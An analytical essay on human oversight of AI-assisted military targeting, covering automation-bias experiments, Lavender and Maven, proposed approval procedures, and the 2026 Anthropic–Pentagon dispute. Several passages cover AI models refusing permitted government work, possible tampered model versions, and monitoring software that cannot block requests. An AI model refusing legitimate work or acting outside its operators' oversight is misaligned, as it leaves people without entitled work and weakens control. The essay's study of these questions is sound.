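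The crews had little preparation for questioning the computer. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. They needed that skill in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. Two aircraft were lost in those 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but by Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements against supposed ballistic missiles hit friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

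The Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to give approval in time, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction could have done. The Army later trained crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley still considered their training too short in 2017 and reported that similar errors recurred in tests.

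Operators can also cause deaths by trusting an automated system too little. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. A rule that tells operators to "exercise judgement" is therefore not enough. Operators need to know which errors the system makes, what information would reveal those errors, and what to do when that information is missing. Such failures still occur, as when USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. Many problems contributed to that incident, some of them systemic, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

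### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, although it is unclassified. Bloomberg saw the document. According to its report, republished by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

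The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, and Bloomberg could not determine whether they reflect lessons from the war on Iran.

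A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. The reply does not specify which decisions count as critical. The phrase "initiates actions" is equally vague, since it could mean sending a drone to take another photograph or launching a missile.

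If it does mean launching a missile, Patriot's automatic mode is the obvious precedent. The machine started the engagement and people were supposed to monitor it. In Hawley's experience, people do this poorly because they must stay alert through hours in which nothing happens and then understand a complicated situation within a minute. The doctrine's warnings against over-reliance show that its writers know of the danger, but the warnings give a crew no extra time or information.

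Doctrine guides commanders but does not by itself authorise anyone to fire. If the rules of engagement require a person to approve each attack, a commander could not let AI initiate one, whatever future the doctrine describes. The important change would come when someone rewrote those rules or the orders under them. Both are often secret, so outsiders may learn of a shift from human approval to human monitoring only after forces have made it.

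### When allies work under different rules

Allies in a coalition must all obey the law of armed conflict, but different treaties bind them, and each government sets its own limits on its forces. An essay in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that a partner's AI model has recommended. The partner's analysts have worked on the target for 16 hours, and the commander has met none of them. The commander has to ask a legal adviser whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own.

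The essay argues that Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. It offers no evidence of how often this happens, but a hypothetical case shows how it could. Suppose the partner's software marks a strike as permissible if staff expect no more than three civilian deaths, while Australian rules require a senior officer's approval if they expect any. If staff expect two deaths, officers from both nations will see the strike marked as permissible. An Australian officer who relied on that mark would exceed their authority without noticing.

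One of the essay's remedies is a script in which the legal adviser asks whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the partner's standard. Another is to require a second officer's approval when a partner supplied the recommendation or when the collateral damage estimate exceeds a threshold. The unit would decide in advance who that officer will be and how much delay to accept. It should also decide what happens if the officer does not answer within 90 seconds. Unless the default is to hold fire, strikes will go ahead without the second approval when the commander is most hurried.

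Allies can settle some differences before the operation. If an Australian commander requests an attack by an ally's munition, the ally could program it with the stricter of the two countries' limits, such as a minimum distance from buildings of 300 metres instead of 100. If the ally refuses, the commander can ask for another weapon or withdraw the request. Withdrawing keeps the commander within Australian rules, but the ally might then attack under its own rules, leaving people who live 200 metres from the target no safer.

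Even under common rules, forces could still fail to recognise one another. The Tornado's crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account, and the nearest battery lacked a set of the coalition's identification codes. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks on 2 March 2026, and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one crewed Kuwaiti jet was probably responsible. Neither account cites automation or a difference in rules of engagement as a cause.

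The loitering munition could make the same kind of mistake on the ground. Its order permits attacks on truck-mounted rocket launchers, which allied armies also have. If an ally's battery drove into the valley at 10:15, it would fit the target description. To prevent this, the commander would need to know the ally's planned movements before launch, have a working link to cancel the search, and have an agreement that no allied launcher will enter the area until the 40 minutes are over.

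## Human judgement when AI recommends or selects targets

Orders set the limits of an attack, but when AI recommends a target, a commander still has to decide whether to strike it. The Cove illustrates this difficulty with an imagined Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve an ally's recommendation. The recommendation arrives at 02:47 with a confidence score of 0.94 and concerns one of seven targets on a list that a combined headquarters has worked on since the previous shift. The Australian legal officer has 30 of the 90 seconds to give advice. No procedure covers the situation, so the commander improvises questions for the legal officer and the ally's intelligence staff. The commander then approves the strike, which goes well, and thinks about it for six months.

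The good result does not show that the decision was sound, since a commander who asked no questions would have had the same result. To make a real decision, the commander needs to know what evidence besides the model's output shows that the target is lawful, who is nearby, and whether anything has changed during the 16 hours the ally's analysts spent on the target.

The score of 0.94 also needs explaining. It might mean that 94% of the model's past recommendations were correct, or only that the image closely resembles the model's training examples. Even a 94% accuracy rate would apply only in conditions like those of the test, because the same model is wrong more often where most vehicles are civilian.

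The commander has to be able to ask someone who knows the answers to these questions, and to refuse the strike if the answers are poor or late. The commander's ability to refuse depends partly on what happens by default. If the strike goes ahead unless the commander objects, a commander who is confused for 90 seconds has in effect approved it.

The figure of 90 seconds comes from analysts' projections of future "decision loops", not from measurement. An earlier essay in The Cove took the figure from those projections and noted that neither the Pentagon nor US Central Command had confirmed it for the war on Iran.

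### How long each recommendation gets

Suppose AI tools produce 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, and one approval cell, working in shifts, has to accept or reject them all. The cell has about 86 seconds for each. If handovers, briefings and technical faults take up a quarter of the day, that falls to 65 seconds. Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If half of them come within four hours, the cell has 29 seconds for each then, even without interruptions.

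More staff can solve much of this problem. With 1,000 recommendations a day, ten cells operating around the clock would have more than 14 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 checks take 333 hours, which requires 14 cells. An armed force that cannot staff 14 cells can still limit the recommendations it accepts to 72 a day for each cell it has.

According to an essay in The Cove, AI systems recommended more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, and forces carried out about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The essay calculates from the second figure that people had at most 48 seconds to review each target. This assumes that a single cell approved all 900 strikes one after another, starting when the war began. Several headquarters can approve strikes at the same time, and planners can approve fixed targets weeks beforehand,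 so the 48-second figure is not evidence of how long anyone spent on a target.

Earlier work by analysts can make a short final decision reasonable. If an analyst has already confirmed from the original imagery that a vehicle is a launcher, the commander may need only a minute to check that nothing has changed. But if the analyst passed on the model's answer without checking it, the commander's one-minute review is the only human check.

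### Experiments on following a machine's advice

People may protect the commander less than these calculations suggest. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Australia. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested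 or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

A quarter of the people with moderate knowledge switched their answers, but some of them switched to a correct one. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so it was often reasonable for them to take advice. The curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might make soldiers trust it more before they learn its limits. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through training, so they did not test this directly.

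*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. The paper compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

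Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the cadets received AI advice in about 520 easier rounds, and the comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

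The experiment also cannot show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets knew more about AI and had practice scores of 77%, against 52% for the civilians. The difference in following wrong advice remained after statistical adjustment for AI background and practice scores, but other differences between the groups could explain it. None of the cadets was a serving officer deciding about a real target.

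Participants can do much worse when they cannot check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images one after another, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

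When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot had told them it could be wrong and the decision was theirs, and they had no time limit. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by 16% on average, although its agreement was uninformative. The task does not model military procedure, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to. One important similarity to the 02:47 decision is that a commander who cannot see the original intelligence also has nothing to check the advice against.

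Experience gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Military operators could come to trust a targeting tool in the same way if it performs well in its first week.

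A tired commander's feeling of certainty may also be a poor guide in the middle of the night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* reports a study of people searching for undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. When participants were tired, their detection with the cues did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

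Advice can also affect value judgements. In one study, 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025, *Robots in the moral loop*). After their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 changed their choice, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no control group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a commander's view of how many civilian deaths are excessive may depend on the most recent advice.

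In the aircraft, robot and moral-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer before they received advice. The commander in the 90-second scenario sees the model's answer first and may never form an independent one. A targeting cell could follow the experiments' order by having an analyst identify the object before seeing the model's label. This would take time, but any disagreement between the analyst and the model would give the commander useful information.

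### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's systems in Gaza are the best-known real examples, but the facts that matter most for judging human approval are still disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of one of these systems, Lavender, based on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in April and May. The Cove summarises both accounts.

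| Question | The reporting | The IDF's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A source of AI-generated lists of targets | "A database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" | Both accept that it exists but disagree about its function |
| What did people do? | Relied heavily on the lists and approved names faster than traditional checks would allow | The systems help human analysts and do not replace them | Disputed |
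| How long did approval take? | About 20 seconds | The figures are "baseless in fact" | Disputed |
| How many identifications were wrong? | About 10% | The same | Disputed |
| How many people were on the list? | About 37,000 | The same | Disputed |

If the last two reported figures were both right, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. The number wrongly attacked could be different, because a person could be listed without being attacked.

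Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. This explanation would shift the important decision from the officer who approved a name to the commander who chose the threshold. That commander would have decided in advance how many mistaken identifications to tolerate, so civilians would not necessarily have been safer.

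Later writers have repeated some of the disputed figures. In an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Peter Layton used the 20-second figure to argue that AI encourages people to favour easy targets and quick action. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper from a European policy centre, cites a law professor's statement that only about 90% of the identified targets were legitimate. Both figures match those of the 2024 investigation and probably come from it, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

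Less is publicly known about Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). Küsters and Conradie summarise reports that it recommended places to bomb, including the homes of junior fighters, faster than any team of analysts could. In its general response, the IDF said that its systems assist analysts. Fast recommendations increase the pressure on reviewers, but we cannot infer from the speed how many recommendations people checked or refused.

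The Cove argues that an army needs a clear approval procedure whether its officers had 20 seconds or 200. That is true, but the remedy depends on what happened. If officers had too little time, more staff might have helped. If commanders had told them to accept a known error rate, more time would have changed little, and the remedy would have been a stricter threshold.

### Maven in the Iran war and the new targeting agents

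The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, combines image recognition with other intelligence to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If the comparison is fair, the Army saved much labour but lost many people who might have noticed a mistake. It could use some of the saving to pay for independent checkers.

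US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran in 2026. Bloomberg, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. This is compatible with the Pentagon's denial that its AI selects or strikes targets autonomously, because software can propose every target while a person still approves each strike. The public record does not show how many targets Maven proposed, how long people spent reviewing them or how many they rejected.

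Küsters and Conradie argue that human approval in both Gaza and Iran is largely a formality, because officers face time pressure, opaque software and institutions that treat accountability as an obstacle. The argument about incentives is plausible, but they give no approval or refusal rates to support it. They add that language models present wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it reasonable to worry that fluent language worsens automation bias, but says researchers have not directly tested this. Küsters and Conradie also attribute the targeting of a school in Minab to the language model inside Maven, which their sources do not establish. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more careful and considers it unclear whether analysts could properly assess the recommendations and intervene.

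NDTV reports that the targeting tools the Pentagon announced in June 2026 include "an interoperable network of AI agents". An agent is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each step. The announcement describes what the Pentagon is building but provides no results.

A network of AI agents would make recommendations harder to check. Suppose one agent finds a vehicle in an image, a second searches intercepted messages for its location, and a third writes the recommendation. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. A commander who saw only the last agent's score of 95% would be too confident in the result.

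The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 expects AI to compare data from several platforms to confirm information. This would be useful if the sources were independent, but two agents that read the same mistaken report will also agree, much as the Patriot operators did about the Navy jet in 2003. A recommendation should therefore show its original sources, not just how many agents reached the same conclusion.

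### Minimum times, second approvers and checklists

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum time for decisions. The Cove suggests four procedures that units could try, along with a record for reviewing strikes afterwards. In the table, the five seconds come from the first proposal, and the 30 seconds for legal advice come from the 90-second scenario. The other times are rough estimates.

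| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | A weapon attacks before anyone can intervene | 5 seconds per engagement |
| Second approver | One officer makes a mistake or defers to the machine | 30 seconds or more |
| Confidence and data source read aloud | The commander misses a weak score, a changed model or a doubtful source | 10 to 15 seconds |
| Flag for suspect data | Staff treat unverified data like any other data | A few seconds to read, longer to prepare |
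| Legal officer's questions | Approval rests on the AI alone, or on an ally's rules | 30 seconds |

In the 90-second scenario, a second person's approval, a 15-second reading and the legal officer's advice would take at least 75 seconds if done one after another, leaving the commander at most 15 seconds to think. These procedures can help only if staff do most of the work before the 90 seconds begin.

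Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group argues that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that additional time helps up to about seven seconds. One of the studies behind these figures tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, a different task from deciding whether a truck is a rocket launcher.

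The five-second minimum might help with a fast weapon when a trained operator has a good display and only needs to spot an obvious error. It would not improve most approvals of AI recommendations, because they already take longer than that. Even the disputed 20-second approvals in Gaza would have met it. Participants in Holbrook's experiment had unlimited time and still followed an adviser that gave random advice more often than not. The group accepts that operators also need training, suitable displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

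The Patriot accidents are also weaker evidence than the group suggests. The group says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute. Patriot might also fall under the exemption for defensive systems. The proposal's main benefit may be legal, because it would make human approval the rule and require commanders to justify exceptions.

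Adding a second approver takes more time but can catch more kinds of error. If The Cove's rule for high-harm or ally-supplied recommendations applied to 200 of the day's 1,000, and each second approval took 30 seconds, the second officers would need only 100 minutes in total. A careful review of the evidence would take much longer.

The benefit of a second officer depends on the two officers judging independently. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, that both officers review all 50, and that each officer would approve one wrong recommendation in five. One officer alone would approve ten. Two officers judging independently would both approve only two, but if the second followed the first, all ten would still go through. The second officer should therefore decide before hearing the first one's answer. No trial shows how well this works in a targeting cell. The experiment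 with 62 cadets suggests that a second opinion can change minds, but not that the resulting decisions are better.

Under The Cove's procedure, the operator would read aloud the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. This takes little effort. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they believed it was still in testing. This suggests that officers might use information about reliability. But the experimenters had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the description of the adviser's testing had no bearing on whether its advice was correct. Reading out a misleading score could make a commander more confident in a bad recommendation. The operator should say something like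 "tested on 40 trucks, none in this region", which is more useful than "0.94".

Flags would mark recommendations when the model was trained on data from an ally or an unknown source, or was recently updated. In The Cove's version, a flag would change the paperwork and the review afterwards but would not stop the strike. This could help investigators, but it would not directly protect people in the target area. In a coalition where an ally supplies 80% of the recommendations, the commander would also see so many flags that they might become meaningless. There is no evidence from trials on either point.

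A flag would offer more protection if it required a check before the attack. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) proposes thresholds at which a human must review a system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The article is mainly about a regional crisis in which fast warnings could push governments towards war, but the idea also suits targeting. For example, an unknown data source could block approval until an analyst had looked at the original image. This might take 20 minutes, and some targets would escape. The article also recommends keeping records that would let auditors examine important AI-assisted decisions, though the records would mostly help with later decisions.

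The legal officer's list has five questions. The first is whether the evidence, without the AI, shows that the target is lawful. The others cover expected civilian harm, the source of the data, Australian rules of engagement, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Thirty seconds leaves six for each question, which is only enough time to hear an answer that someone has already found. Staff could settle the questions about data and rules of engagement hours earlier and use the final seconds for anything that has changed.

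The first question is the most valuable, because the experiments suggest people use advice far better when they can check it. If the answer is no, the legal officer should advise the commander to refuse, whatever the score. No published trial has tested the list, and a rushed officer could answer "yes" to all five questions out of habit.

Armed forces could test these procedures fairly cheaply in an exercise. Trainers could plant 20 wrong recommendations among 200, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, and count how many each cell approved. Some cells would use a second approver or the legal questions, while others would work as usual. Trainers would also have to count the correct recommendations each cell refused, because a cell can avoid every mistaken strike by approving nothing.

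The exercise should include tired staff, a tight deadline and a senior officer who wants results, so that it also shows whether people feel able to refuse. The Cove ends by reminding commanders that they can say no, but an officer is more likely to do so if the unit has practised refusing and nobody treats a careful refusal as a failure.

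## Control when suppliers or models change

A targeting cell that has practised refusing bad recommendations has learned to spot the errors of one particular model. Its officers may know that the model misidentifies water tankers as launchers at dusk. If a new version identifies tankers reliably but misidentifies buses as troop carriers, the officers will be watching for the wrong error. Weapons with fixed designs rarely cause this problem. Once an army has bought a rifle, the manufacturer can't alter it, forbid soldiers to fire it at certain targets or take it back.

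The supplier of a commercial AI model may keep the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, on its own computers and sell only access. The supplier can then update the model, restrict its use or end the service. The armed force still bears the legal duties in an attack, whatever the supplier does.

System integrators build a model into a larger product with maps, sensor feeds and a display, and may hold the main contract with the armed force. An integrator can change the model's recommendations without changing the model itself, by altering the instructions it receives or the documents it searches.

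A supplier has less power over a model that runs on the customer's own network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit by the AI company Anthropic, describes this arrangement for the company's language model, Claude. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it can't see users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. A sudden change is therefore more likely when troops use a model through the supplier's own service than when they use a copy on a classified network.

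### Who can enforce limits on a classified network

Limits on a commercial model can come from the contract, technical safeguards or the state's own rules. The first three examples below are from the Anthropic case.

| Source of the limit | Example | Who can enforce it on a classified network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A usage policy that prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | The supplier, by going to court or refusing further business | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
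| Safeguards trained into the model | The model refuses some requests | Nobody needs to act after delivery, but the armed force can test for refusals and reject the model | The model may refuse a proper request or accept an improper one |
| Monitoring software around the model | Software that gives each prompt a risk score | The armed force or its contractor, because Anthropic can't read the scores | The software on Claude's government version can't block anything |
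| The state's own rules | Rules of engagement, the directive on autonomous weapons | Commanders, military lawyers, inspectors and courts | The government that must obey the rules can often rewrite them |

Anthropic's usage policy bound the Pentagon only by contract. If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone and let it choose targets, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. An integrator is well placed to notice this kind of use, but has a commercial reason not to report its customer.

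Safeguards inside the model are harder to evade but less precise. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. In targeting, a refusal could harm civilians. If a model declined to summarise violent messages about a house, an analyst in a hurry might miss the one that mentioned children upstairs.

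The state's rules are the only limits that apply whichever model a force uses. They also cover what people do with the model's output, which may be hidden from both the supplier and the model.

### Anthropic's two restrictions and the January 2026 strategy

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. That July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement. The partners accepted a usage policy that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these restrictions were in force.

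In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Defense Secretary Hegseth made the department's demand a general rule in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Under that provision, a supplier could not prohibit any use that the law allowed.

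The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is departmental policy, not law. If the department weakened it, an "any lawful use" clause would give the supplier no grounds to object, whereas Anthropic's clause would still have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. The strategy therefore leaves it mainly to the department to set its own limits where the law is absent or unclear.

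Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses by email from December to early March. Amodei wrote that the restrictions were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

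Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

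The formal determination came on 3 March. Michael warned in a supporting memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

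### Opposite rulings under two statutes

The department had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the department's need to secure AI "during an active military conflict" than to one company's finances.

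The final rulings also differed. The table relies on Judge Lin's order and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a summary for contractors.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
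| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |

The different definitions explain why both courts could be right about the meaning of "supply chain risk", but not why they disagreed about the government's motive, since both were considering the same events.

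Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, and the department stopped relying on the claim that it could. The department argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. She answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and noted that the department had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She left the department free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

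*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. The majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never changed the model again. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026), by a law firm, explains that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Judge Lin gave a different account of what may be the same episode. She found that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor, and that Amodei had then confirmed the company had no objection.

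The majority also noted that Anthropic could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This argument is weak if the department controls installation, as Judge Lin found it does. The concern about training is more serious, because testers can't try every request, so a clean test record can't rule out a rare refusal. But this is true of every supplier's model, so by itself it justifies better tests and a backup, not excluding one company.

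Judge Henderson dissented, reading the second law as requiring malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including by the full court, on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second still lets the department exclude Claude from its contracts. Mondaq advises that contractors have to remove Claude only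 if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to use in an autonomous weapon.

### OpenAI's agreement and its "safety layer"

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If officials followed the January strategy, OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused.

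The court record contains only a hostile description of OpenAI's terms. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". His account is weak evidence of what the contract says, because he was an angry competitor, but it suggests that the companies chose different kinds of limit. Anthropic wanted a written prohibition that it had no technical means of enforcing, while OpenAI appears to have relied at least partly on technical safeguards.

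A technical safeguard could protect people better than a contract clause if it works on a network the supplier can't see. Judging OpenAI's safeguard would require knowing whether it can block requests or only record them, where it runs, and who can change its settings. The government version of Claude has monitoring software that only records. If a safeguard must permit every lawful use, it can't stop one that the supplier considers too dangerous.

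Safeguard software has trouble recognising when a model is part of an autonomous weapon. Suppose a program sends a model a photograph to determine whether the truck in it is a rocket launcher. The answer might go to an analyst with an hour to check it or to a munition already in its dive. The safeguard can't distinguish these uses unless it receives information about the whole system. The integrator and the armed force can, so a limit on autonomous attack has to bind them as well.

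### Should a company be able to refuse?

The democratic argument for the department's position is strong. Voters can replace a government and Congress can change the law, but the public can't remove a company's directors. An army that uses models from five suppliers, each with its own list of prohibited uses, also faces a practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

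That uncertainty would be worst during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the arrangement was bad, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

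The argument is weaker against a company that states its limits before signing and offers to leave if the customer disagrees, because the government can buy from someone else, as Hegseth said it could. The argument would be stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same limits, because companies would be restricting the use of force without voters' approval.

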